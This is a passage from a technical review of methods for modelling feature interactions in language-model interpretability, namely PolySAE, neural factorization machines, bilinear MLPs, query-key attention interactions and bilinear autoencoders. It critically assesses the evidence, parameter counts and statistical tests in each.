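In a factorization machine, a variable's main effect and its embedding are separate parameters. In PolySAE they are not. For all four language models in the experiments, $p$ has as many entries as the activation vector, so $C^{(1)}$ is a square matrix. Unless it happens to be singular, it has an inverse, and $p$ can be recovered from the linear reconstruction $y_1 = C^{(1)}p$:

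$$p = \big(C^{(1)}\big)^{-1}y_1$$

The quadratic and cubic terms depend on the code only through $p$, and therefore only through $y_1$, so the decoder is equivalent to a linear decoder followed by a fixed cubic function of its output.

Koromilas and colleagues share $U$ between the terms so that the interactions are compositions of the same features the linear part uses.

Two features that point the same way must interact identically with every other feature. Likewise, two sets of features whose directions add up to the same vector get the same correction, so the decoder cannot represent an interaction in one pair of features but not in another pair with the same sum.

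The outputs are also restricted. All quadratic effects in GPT-2 Small lie in a subspace with 64 of the 768 dimensions, and those in Gemma-2-2B lie in one with 128 of 2,304. In GPT-2 Small, the brand direction for "Starbucks" must be a linear combination of the same 64 columns used for every other pair. This may work for shifts that many compounds share, such as "this is a proper name", but it is a poor fit for information specific to one company.

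PolySAE also cannot distinguish "Starbucks" from a film star's coffee if both produce the same code, because its decoder adds the brand direction in both cases. Only the encoder can separate them, by giving the features different strengths or activating another feature.

### Parameters and training cost

A plain SAE for GPT-2 Small has 2 × 768 × 16,384 weights plus 17,152 offsets, or 25,182,976 parameters. PolySAE adds

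$$768^2 + 768\,(64 + 64) + 2 = 688{,}130$$

which is 2.7 percent more. The full pair table, at about 103 billion numbers, would be roughly 150,000 times as large as this addition.

Most of the added parameters are the 589,824 entries of $C^{(1)}$, which belong to the linear part. They do not let it represent anything new, since one can write any linear decoder as $C^{(1)}U^\top$. The interactions use 98,306 parameters, or one for every 1,365 possible pairs. Training took 108 minutes instead of 90 and used 1.19 GB more memory.

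### Better probing, similar reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues trained plain and polynomial versions of three SAE types on four language models. The types were TopK; BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active features to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more than others; and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside the large one.

The main test is sparse probing. For each yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, a simple classifier is trained on the one feature whose average strength differs most between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts. The questions come from six datasets, which cover professions, news topics, languages, programming languages, and the sentiment and category of product reviews. The score is F1, which combines the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of "yes" texts it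 finds.

| Model | SAE type | F1, plain | F1, PolySAE | Error, plain | Error, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | 67.1 | 77.9 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| | BatchTopK | 65.7 | 78.0 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Matryoshka | 65.7 | 77.7 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | TopK | 71.2 | 77.0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| | BatchTopK | 65.0 | 77.3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| | Matryoshka | 64.2 | 74.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | TopK | 75.9 | 81.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
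| | BatchTopK | 64.6 | 76.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| | Matryoshka | 64.4 | 72.1 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TopK | 67.7 | 68.4 | 1.59 | 1.65 |
| | BatchTopK | 64.8 | 69.4 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| | Matryoshka | 60.9 | 65.6 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

PolySAE has the higher F1 in all twelve comparisons, by about 8 points on average. The gain is smallest on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, and with TopK it is only 0.7 points. In that comparison, PolySAE does worse on two of the six datasets, by 4.9 points on professions and 7.3 on sentiment.

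PolySAE does not improve reconstruction overall. Its error is higher than the plain SAE's in seven comparisons, equal in two, and lower in three, all of them with Matryoshka SAEs. Because PolySAE contains the plain SAE as a special case, its lowest possible training error cannot be higher, so the most likely explanation is that training did not find the best solution. The rank ablation supports this. Koromilas and colleagues tried 25 combinations of quadratic and cubic rank on GPT-2 Small, with each rank between 64 and 768. The error ranged from 0.55 to 0.79, and raising the ranks did not lower it, although a larger rank can represent anything a smaller one can. The plain TopK SAE had an error of 0.52, lower than all 25.

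Other ablations are more favorable to PolySAE. It kept its lead in probing with 4 to 128 active features, and the lead was larger at the upper end of that range. Its scores also varied less between dictionaries of about 2,000 and 16,000 features.

Another table reports how much F1 rises when the classifier gets five features instead of one. If we add these gains to the scores above, averaged over the three SAE types, PolySAE's lead shrinks from 11.7 to 4.1 points on GPT-2 Small and from 3.3 to 0.3 on Gemma-2-2B. It stays near 9 on both Pythia models. So on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, much of PolySAE's advantage comes from putting into one feature information that a plain SAE spreads over several. That part of the advantage is useful to someone who reads features one at a time, but it doesn't show that PolySAE found information the plain SAE lacks.

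### Where the probing gain could come from

The classifiers take only the code $z$ as input, not the quadratic or cubic terms, and the encoder that produces $z$ has the same form in both models. Any benefit from interactions must therefore be indirect. Koromilas and colleagues favor the plausible explanation that the decoder handles some combinations itself, which lets the encoder learn cleaner features.

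But PolySAE also changes the linear part of the decoder, replacing a free matrix with the product of an orthonormal matrix and a square one. This changes training even if the two forms can represent the same decoders. Training an SAE with the factorized decoder but with $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ fixed at zero would distinguish the two explanations. Koromilas and colleagues report no such control.

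They don't report a parameter-matched SAE either, though this omission seems less important. Each feature of a plain SAE uses 1,537 parameters, so the 688,130 extra parameters would be enough for 448 more features, an increase of 2.7 percent. An increase that small seems very unlikely to raise F1 by ten points on GPT-2 Small.

Probing is also a weak test of whether a dictionary has found the network's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.69 on sparse probing, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. Their experiments included layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer that PolySAE uses, and the same amount of training text from the same collection, but their dictionaries were larger and had more active features, so the scores are not directly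 comparable. PolySAE's average lead is bigger than the gap between trained and partly random SAEs, which suggests that its codes really are different but doesn't show that they are closer to what the network computes.

The same paper gives a reason not to give too much weight to PolySAE's reconstruction error. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance, so two dictionaries with similar errors can differ greatly in quality.

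Koromilas and colleagues also measure the Wasserstein distance between a feature's strengths in the two classes, which is the average amount the strengths in one class would have to move to match those in the other. PolySAE's distances are typically 2 to 10 times as large. However, doubling every strength in a code doubles the distance without separating the classes any better. On Gemma-2-2B with TopK, the distance grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 on all six datasets, including the two where F1 fell. This uniform increase looks more like a change of scale than better separation.

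### Judging pairs with a language model

Koromilas and colleagues first looked at examples to see whether the learned interactions make sense. Some are convincing. In a sentence about weight training, a fitness feature and a feature for "train" and "rail" are both active on "train", and together they give the right meaning. A feature for allegations and one for "level" are both active in "accusations leveled against". Other examples are harder to follow, such as a feature for "bound" and "ice" paired with one for guns in a sentence about a Texas gun law. The strength of an interaction hardly correlates with how often its features co-activate, which the researchers take as a sign of real composition.

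They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs whose interaction strength was not negligible. It scored 8,550 of those 70,000 (12 percent) above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The prompt contained typical tokens for each feature and example sentences in which both were active. The task was to rate how strongly each sentence matched the composite concept that the two features imply. The prompt did not include the interaction direction or its effect on the reconstruction. If a coffee feature and a star feature both fire correctly on "Starbucks", the pair can score highly even if its interaction term in the decoder is meaningless.

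The 12 percent is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because two features of a plain SAE that are active on the same token will sometimes imply a sensible combination too. Koromilas and colleagues did not have the judge rate random co-active pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether this happens for 2 percent of pairs or 20. To test the interactions themselves, they could show the judge what each interaction direction promotes in the model's output, with directions from other pairs mixed in.

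### Steering with the sum of two directions

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it generates text, to see how the text changes. Koromilas and colleagues chose 27 compound concepts and 12 prompts for each, and added the directions of the two component features at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. With PolySAE's directions for "secret" and "WikiLeaks", the model continued a sentence about a website with "leaked documents". It continued with a list of names when it was not steered or was steered with the plain SAE's directions. They report a mean rank improvement of 41.5 over all 324 cases.

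The vector in this test is $d_i + d_j$, the sum of the two linear directions, without the interaction direction $C^{(2)}(u_i \odot u_j)$. The results may show something about PolySAE's linear features, but they cannot show that its interaction terms encode compounds. If the model produces "leaked documents" from the sum alone, its later layers must have combined the two directions, which makes this a downstream interaction.

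Some of the contrasts with the plain SAE are also less clear than they look. For a prompt about a cross-border project, the features for Canada and oil led to "Keystone XL" with PolySAE and to "Trans Mountain pipeline" with the plain SAE. Both are Canadian oil pipelines, but only one counted as the target. In other examples, the plain SAE's directions did not change the text. An added vector that is too short can cause this, so a fair comparison requires vectors of equal length.

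A direct test would add the interaction direction on its own, or compare $d_i + d_j$ with and without it.

### A factorization machine for the reconstruction error

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) used a neural factorization machine to try to predict what an SAE leaves out. *Neural Factorization Machines for Sparse Predictive Analytics* (He and Chua, 2017) introduced this model for recommenders. The model computes the pairwise products of an ordinary factorization machine but keeps the coordinates as a list, then passes the list through a small neural network that can add higher-order effects.

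Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model with three billion parameters. The factorization machine took the feature strengths as input and predicted the reconstruction error, using a linear part and a nonlinear part with embeddings of length 300. On held-out text, adding its prediction lowered the error by 23.4 percent, from 0.367 to 0.281.

The linear correction had an average size of 0.2773 and the nonlinear correction 0.0130, or 95.5 and 4.5 percent of their sum. These percentages do not measure how much error each correction removed.

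The large linear share is not very surprising. If an SAE reconstructs the activation as $Df + b$ and the correction adds $Wf + b'$, the sum is $(D + W)f + b + b'$, which is another linear decoder. If the original decoder were already optimal for its inputs, $W$ could not improve it. But the baseline used only the 250 strongest features on each token, while the SAE's error in its original setting was 0.136. The remaining features can partly compensate for correlated ones that were dropped, so refitting the decoder to the 250 features, without any interaction terms, might have achieved most of the 23 percent.

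Even the 4.5 percent may not consist entirely of interactions. The printed formula for the nonlinear part halves the squared sum but not the sum of squares subtracted from it, which leaves minus half of each feature's own square in the result. If the code matches this formula, part of the nonlinear correction is curvature in single features.

Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured the change in the model's predictions using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The correction reduced the excess divergence by 29.8 percent. The linear part alone produced the same reduction, while the nonlinear part alone produced a reduction of 0.9 percent.

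### Training both parts together

In a second design, Claflin trained the SAE and the factorization machine at the same time. The error was 0.162, which is 41.3 percent lower than the 0.275 for an SAE alone. If the figures are on the same scale, both errors are higher than the first SAE's 0.136, so part of the reduction may come from a weak baseline. Training used only 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the number used for most of the PolySAE dictionaries.

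The added parts were also large, with about 160 million of the 496 million parameters (32 percent), the same size as a second decoder matrix for this model. The nonlinear part accounted for about 3 percent of the total.

Claflin stresses that this small nonlinear part achieved 16.5 percent of the total improvement by itself. In the KL test, the linear part alone reduced the divergence by 50.9 percent, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6 percent, and both together by 51.9 percent. The nonlinear part alone therefore achieves about a sixth of the combined reduction, but adding it to the linear part reduces the divergence by only one more percentage point, or about 2 percent of the combined reduction. Claflin acknowledges that the linear gains largely overlap with the nonlinear ones.

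Joint training also produced two groups of features, one with short weight vectors and one with longer ones. The features with short vectors contributed relatively more through the added parts. Claflin reads this as evidence that networks store the identity of concepts separately from the way concepts combine. But the dictionary has two routes to the output, so the grouping could reflect its architecture rather than the language model.

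### The two-by-two test

The most direct evidence for interactions in *Feature Integration Spaces* comes from an experiment on formality and emotion. Claflin trained a second SAE on the hidden values of the nonlinear part, which produced 7,500 "integration features". He then ran texts through it that were either formal or informal, and either emotional or neutral. Feature 4022 responded most strongly to the differences between the four kinds of text (p = 2.85 × 10⁻⁹).

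Claflin then fixed this feature at several multiples of its normal strength and recorded how the scores of four groups of words changed. Each group had three words. The formal, unemotional group, for example, was "perhaps", "therefore" and "consequently". The changes were not additive in formality and emotion (p = 0.027).

If none of the 7,500 candidates had a real effect, a test at the 5 percent level would still flag about 375 of them. The first result remains significant after correcting for this, since multiplying its p-value by 7,500 gives 0.00002. The second is harder to assess. Multiplying its p-value of 0.027 by 7,500 would be too harsh, because Claflin chose the feature for its response to the texts and not for its effect on the words. But the response and the effect are unlikely to be independent, and correcting for even two tests would raise the p-value to 0.054. A second feature,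 chosen because it did not respond to the texts, showed no such effect, but this one comparison cannot establish how often the effect occurs among features that do respond.

The four cells in the test are groups of output words, so a significant interaction means that the feature affects one group more than the sum of the two traits would predict. An ordinary feature for casual intensifiers such as "totally" and "literally" would produce the same result with a single fixed direction and no product terms. Showing that formality and emotion interact inside the model would require varying both features and measuring the contrast between the four combinations.

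Reading the integration features directly did not help. The tokens on which they were strongest were mostly words like "that" and closing parentheses.

### How much of the error is interaction?

Reconstruction measurements in both papers suggest that low-rank interactions explain little of the error, although both papers present interactions as important structure that plain SAEs miss. PolySAE's interaction terms did not lower reconstruction error on average. In Claflin's first experiment, the correction removed less than a quarter of the error, and the nonlinear part made up 4.5 percent of the correction. If the nonlinear part was responsible for a similar share of the error removed, interactions would account for about 1 percent of the original error.

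The PolySAE result is the weaker of the two on this point, because its training evidently missed better solutions. Claflin's result partly avoids that problem, since the first SAE was already fixed when the factorization machine was trained, but it comes from one layer of one model and a short training run.

Neither result rules out interactions that follow no shared pattern. A plain SAE can give common compounds their own entries, which removes them from the error that an interaction term could reduce. Rare compounds barely affect the mean error. If a pair occurs on one token in 100,000, reconstructing those tokens perfectly would lower the mean error by about 0.001 percent, even if the interaction completely determines the model's behavior on them.

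## Bilinear layers and quadratic features

In PolySAE, the encoder computes the feature strengths and the decoder then multiplies them together. Another design multiplies projections of the activation vector itself, so directions of the input interact before the input is split into features. Parts of ordinary language models already work this way, and researchers can read the interactions in those parts from the weights instead of estimating them from text.

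### Bilinear MLPs

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Many current models use gated MLPs. These compute two projections of the input, pass one through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two entry by entry. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a version without the nonlinear function:

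$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

The bilinear language models reached the same loss as standard ones when trained for the same time, and a marginally worse loss when trained on the same amount of data.

Entry $a$ of the result is $(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x)$, which equals $x^\top(w_a v_a^\top)x$. For any output direction, such as the score for one class, the entries add up to a single quadratic form $x^\top Q x$, where $Q$ holds a weight for every pair of input entries. Since $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are the same number, $Q$ can be made symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

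$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i^\top x)^2$$

This is a sum of squares with no cross terms. Dropping the terms with the smallest eigenvalues gives the best approximation of $Q$ for a given rank. None of this requires running the model on data.

It may seem odd that a sum of squares can represent an interaction. Let $s$ and $c$ be the strengths of star and coffee in the input. Their product is

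$$sc = \tfrac14(s+c)^2 - \tfrac14(s-c)^2$$

If only one of them is present, the two terms cancel. If both have strength 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. A pure product therefore appears as two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the same size and opposite signs. Main effects fit the same formula if the input gets an extra entry that always equals 1, since multiplying any other entry by it leaves that entry unchanged.

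### Overfitting visible in the weights

Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear classifiers on images of clothing and handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

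Without regularization, the top eigenvectors put a lot of weight on a few outlying pixels. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits and left fewer large eigenvalues. Test accuracy changed little. It was 97.6 percent without noise, 98.1 percent at two moderate noise levels, and 97.2 percent at the highest level, where the noise was about three times as large as an average digit. Inspecting the eigenvectors therefore exposed a fault that was barely visible in test accuracy. However, the model with the most digit-like eigenvectors was also the least accurate.

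The overfitted patterns also affected predictions. Pearce and colleagues built a mask from them by hand, using only pixels at the edge that are active in fewer than 1 percent of images. Adding the mask to other images made the unregularized model misclassify them much more often than adding a shuffled version of it did.

### A negation circuit

For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear model on simple stories and used SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. In the circuit they chose as an illustration, an output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone, so the circuit works roughly like a logical AND.

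The two outlying eigenvalues for this feature are 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair that a pure product would have. Their eigenvectors alone predict the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active. On those tokens, they explain about 58 percent of the variation, leaving about 42 percent for the many small interactions.

Across three bilinear language models, most output features had a correlation above 0.75 with an approximation from just two eigenvectors. That figure covers only tokens on which the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other tokens. A few eigenvectors can apparently predict how strong an active feature is, but it is less clear whether they can predict when it becomes active, which a description of a circuit also needs.

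The bigger practical limitation is that the model has to be trained with bilinear MLPs. Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, so if several concepts whose directions overlap contribute to one output, each eigenvector may be a mixture of them.

### Attention scores as feature interactions

Attention needs no redesign, because its scores are already bilinear. An attention head gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 (the softmax), and copies information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. If $x$ is the current token's activation vector and $y$ an earlier token's, the score is, up to a constant factor,

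$$(W_Q x)^\top(W_K y) = x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y$$

The vector $W_Q x$ is called the query and $W_K y$ the key. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats $W_Q^\top W_K$ as a single low-rank matrix. Its rank is at most the head dimension, often 64 or 128, because both factors map activations down to that dimension. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix is 768 by 768 and has rank at most 64.

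Now replace both activation vectors with their SAE descriptions. The score becomes

$$\sum_i\sum_j z_i\,z'_j\;d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,d_j$$

plus terms for the offsets and reconstruction errors, where $z$ and $z'$ are the codes of the two tokens. With 16,384 features, the table of weights $d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_j$ has 268 million entries and still has rank at most 64. This is a factorization machine in which each feature has one embedding for the current token, $W_Q d_i$, and another for the earlier token, $W_K d_i$.

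An attention head's weight for two features is part of how the model works even if they never occurred together in training, whereas a recommender's weight for such a pair is a guess extrapolated from other pairs.

The factored form can still force the model into mistakes. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues often found heads that correctly made "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The head's attention to "keep" depends on the current word but not the next one, and its effect on the prediction once it attends depends on "keep" and the next word but not the current one. The same head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Avoiding this would require a genuine third-order interaction among the three words.

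If 64 features are active on each token, a single attention score sums the contributions of 4,096 feature pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that a rule based on one positive pair can fail when negative pairs outweigh it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the whole table from the weights and applies the softmax to each row to find features that direct attention to a few others and features that attract attention. In real text, however, the softmax is taken over tokens, each with many active features, so these simulated attention shares may not match the head's behavior.

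*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses a dictionary related to the SAE, separates main effects from interactions by splitting each query and key into an average part and a specific part. The average query combined with a specific key shows which tokens the head attends to regardless of the current token. A specific query combined with a specific key gives the interaction. In the head the paper examines, these interactions are quite sparse, and one pair is much stronger than all the others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits $W_Q$ and $W_K$ themselves into rank-one pieces instead of using a dictionary of activations, so the interactions are between pieces.

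### Tracing attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the most detailed application so far. It lists the feature pairs that contribute most to an attention head's score. Anthropic's earlier method, attribution graphs, took the attention pattern as given, so it could show that the model copied a word from an earlier token but not why the model attended to that token.

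Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name on the earlier "Sally", only in the inputs to these heads' attention scores, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

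With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", two separate interactions lead to "Sue". "Mary" on the current token interacts with "token after Mary" on the earlier one, and a feature for names of aunts and uncles interacts with its counterpart. The cross terms are weak. As a table, this is close to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank 2, so no single shared pattern could explain the score.

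One example of a main effect comes from a multiple-choice question. Some heads tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature whatever the current token is, and do so more strongly when the context calls for an answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with interventions that included moving that feature to a wrong option.

Kamath and colleagues found that when a model is asked whether a banana is yellow, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention scores of a group of heads that leads to "yes" and lowers those of a group that leads to "no". The pair "red" and "banana" does the opposite. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also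 seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

This evidence comes from a few selected prompts, but the interventions make it stronger than a list of large weights would be. The method explains attention scores, not the final attention shares, which also depend on the scores of all other tokens. It does not yet find the important negative interactions automatically. In the multiple-choice example, reconstruction errors hid where the "correct answer" features came from.

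### How many dimensions one interaction uses

The head dimension is only an upper limit on a head's rank. To make attention more efficient, *Attend at the Right Resolution* (2026) chooses a separate rank for each head according to how much error is acceptable. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) measures the rank of a single concept. It averages the matrix $qk^\top$ over cases where the query and key match on the concept, then subtracts the average over cases where they do not. The rank of the difference is the number of dimensions that the match uses.

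In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, matching a category such as fruits or animals took one dimension. For prompts about which object is in which box, matching by position in the list usually took two or three dimensions, and matching by the object's name usually took nine or ten. Swapping the five category dimensions between two tokens moved much, but not all, of the attention from one to the other, so other features must also contribute.

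This method does not use SAEs, but the researcher has to decide in advance which concept to look for. Lee and colleagues also tested it on small attention heads trained on two known variables. It recovered the right ranks when the head had enough dimensions for both variables. When the head had too few, the variables shared dimensions and the recovered ranks were wrong. A low measured rank therefore does not prove that an interaction is simple.

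### Autoencoders that reconstruct products

Bilinear autoencoders bring quadratic forms to the activations of ordinary language models. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, reconstruct the table of products $X = xx^\top$ instead of the vector $x$. For $x = (1, 2)$, this table is

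$$X = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Each feature has a symmetric matrix $W_i$ instead of a direction. Its strength is $z_i = x^\top W_i x$, and the reconstruction is $\hat X = \sum_i z_i W_i$. The assumption that a few such matrices are enough for each activation is the quadratic representation hypothesis. Dooms and colleagues adopt it as a working assumption and compare three versions:

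| Version | Matrix of one feature | What the feature measures |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | $w_i w_i^\top$ | the square of one projection |
| Composite | a sparse weighted sum of matrices $w_j w_j^\top$ from a shared pool | a weighted sum of a few squares |
| Quadratic | the same sum without the sparsity | a quadratic form of any rank |

In the experiments, 8,192 features share a pool of 16,384 terms, and a composite feature uses about 16 of these terms on average. The trained models are a little more flexible than the form shown in the table, because each term can multiply two different directions instead of squaring one.

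Like PolySAE's squared terms, the square of a single projection is not an interaction. A sum of two squares is large whenever either projection is large, although Dooms and colleagues describe it as a detector for both directions together. Detecting a conjunction requires terms of opposite sign, as in the negation circuit.

### The kernel trick

For activations with 1,024 entries, $X$ has over a million. Storing 8,192 full matrices would take 8.6 billion numbers, and the training error seems to require building $\hat X$ for every token. Expanding the square avoids this:

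$$\|\hat X - X\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j \langle W_i, W_j\rangle - 2\sum_i z_i^2 + \|x\|^4$$

The angle brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. The middle term is simple because $\langle W_i, X\rangle$ is just $z_i$. If $W_i = l_i r_i^\top$, then

$$\langle W_i, W_j\rangle = (l_i^\top l_j)(r_i^\top r_j)$$

so the whole calculation needs only inner products of ordinary vectors.

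For $x = (1,2)$ and two atomic features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the strengths are 1 and 4. The reconstruction has the correct diagonal but has zeros instead of 2s off the diagonal, so the squared error is 4 + 4 = 8. The formula also gives 17 − 34 + 25 = 8.

The trick saves memory, but computation still grows with the square of the number of features. This was not a problem at the sizes tested. The 2026 autoencoders each trained in about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

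### Reconstruction compared with an SAE

On every second layer of Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), the quadratic version had the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic. Results on Gemma-3-1B were similar. This order is expected, since each version is more flexible than the next. The advantage of composite over atomic features is the more useful result, because composites remain fairly simple. At layer 18, five dimensions capture most of them well.

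An SAE reconstructs $x$ rather than $xx^\top$, so its error needs a correction before it can be compared with these. If $x$ and $\hat x$ both have length 1 and the SAE's squared error is $s$, the error of $\hat x\hat x^\top$ is $2s - s^2/2$, or roughly twice as large. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoders had a lower error than a TopK SAE on most layers.

The comparison is still not quite fair because the SAE could use only 32 features per token, while the bilinear autoencoders had a sparsity penalty but no fixed limit. When Dooms and Gauderis imposed a limit in the earlier work, they had to allow more than 500 active features to get competitive reconstructions. The bilinear autoencoders' lower error may therefore come from less sparse codes as well as from useful products.

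Dooms and colleagues also prove that atomic features are far more selective than linear ones, by a factor of about $10^{56}$ in one example. The gap arises because they apply the same threshold to a projection and its square. A square above 0.5 means a projection above 0.71 in size, and a linear feature with that higher threshold would be just as selective.

### Same subspace, different dictionaries

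Because a bilinear autoencoder is linear in $X$, researchers can compare two of them exactly from their weights. Dooms and Gauderis found that two runs with different random starting values were over 99 percent similar in how they map $X$ to $\hat X$. In the 2026 experiments, agreement between autoencoders with similar sparsity penalties exceeded 90 percent, and it remained high between the atomic, composite and quadratic versions.

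This result is nontrivial. A symmetric 1,024-by-1,024 table has 524,800 free entries, so 8,192 features span at most 1.6 percent of the space of such tables. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by only about 1.6 percent.

The individual features agreed much less. With the best one-to-one matching, the 2026 autoencoders scored between 15 and 50 percent, and even lower across versions. In the 2025 work, the score was 0.5 to 0.6. An autoencoder compared with itself scored only 0.65 to 0.8 there, because its features overlap, so the gap is real but smaller than a maximum of 1 would suggest.

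The reason is the same rotational freedom as in factor models. Good reconstruction determines the subspace but not the features within it. Only the sparsity penalty and the restriction on each $W_i$ favor one rotation over another. Strictly atomic features should be easier to identify, since a mixture of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two and is therefore not allowed. Composites allow such mixtures, and their features did vary especially strongly between runs.

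Dooms and Gauderis argue that the consistency of the whole matters more than that of single features, because their analyses work equally well after a rotation. This holds for questions such as whether two autoencoders preserve the same products. But someone who labels a single feature, such as Dooms and colleagues' feature for the word "drug" in the context of coffee, smoking and alcohol, would need to see it reappear in other runs before concluding that the model has such a unit. The agreement also shows only that the subspace is a stable property of the activations, not that later layers use it.

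### What the missing sign costs

Since $(-x)(-x)^\top = xx^\top$, a bilinear autoencoder computes the same feature values for an activation vector and its negative. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage when a model stores one concept along both ends of a line, because an SAE would need two features for it. But the two ends can also mean opposite things. In the negation circuit, the feature that promotes positive words has a counterpart that promotes negative ones, and their directions have a cosine similarity of −0.975. A feature that squares the projection onto this line would be equally strong for both.

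The loss is smaller for $X$ as a whole, which determines $x$ completely except for its overall sign. If activations also have a component $m$ that is always positive, the product of $m$ and the sentiment component $s$ has the sign of $s$. A composite feature can compute it as

$$(m+s)^2 - (m-s)^2 = 4ms$$

Dooms and colleagues show a feature whose sign is meaningful. It is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on other uses of "for". Adding a constant entry to $x$, as Pearce and colleagues do for biases, would make such signed information available even if the activations had no constant component.

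The sign matters again when a researcher wants to change the model's behavior. Later layers take a vector as input, but $\hat X$ is a matrix. The obvious vector to use is its leading eigenvector, but this has no definite sign, so the researcher would have to take the sign from the original activation. Dooms and colleagues leave such interventions to future work, so there is no causal evidence yet that a language model uses these quadratic features.

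## Sparse selection and the hierarchy rule

Low-rank factorization works badly for pairs that share no pattern, such as "silicon valley" and "hot dog". The alternative is to give every pair its own weight and have the fitting procedure set most of the weights to zero. The usual tool is the lasso, a form of regression that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996.

### The lasso on product terms

The lasso adds a penalty on the size of each coefficient. With all main effects and all product terms in the model, it minimizes

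$$\frac12\sum_n\Big(y_n-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j x_{nj}-\sum_{j<k}\theta_{jk}x_{nj}x_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_j|\beta_j|+\sum_{j<k}|\theta_{jk}|\Big)$$

where $n$ runs over the cases. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions*, call this the all-pairs lasso. To see where the zeros come from, scale every column of data to length 1 and let $c$ be the inner product of one column with whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Ordinary regression would set that column's coefficient to $c$. The lasso moves it toward zero by $\lambda$ and stops at zero, so with $\lambda = 1$ a $c$ of 3 becomes 2 and a $c$ of 0.8 becomes 0.

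This penalty does not connect a product to the two variables it came from. Products also outnumber main effects (435 to 30 with 30 variables), so some will fit the noise by chance. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, write that the all-pairs lasso tends to favor spurious interactions over true main effects.

The coding of the variables can make this worse. Suppose $x$ and $z$ are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $y = x + z$, so there is no interaction. The correlation of $y$ with $x$ is 0.71, but its correlation with the product $xz$ is 0.82, so the lasso would select the product first. Bien and colleagues avoid this by centering the variables before multiplying them, which reduces the product's correlation with $y$ to zero. The problem is smaller for rare features. If $x$ and $z$ are each 1 in only 0.4 percent of cases, the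 product's correlation with $y$ is about 0.09.

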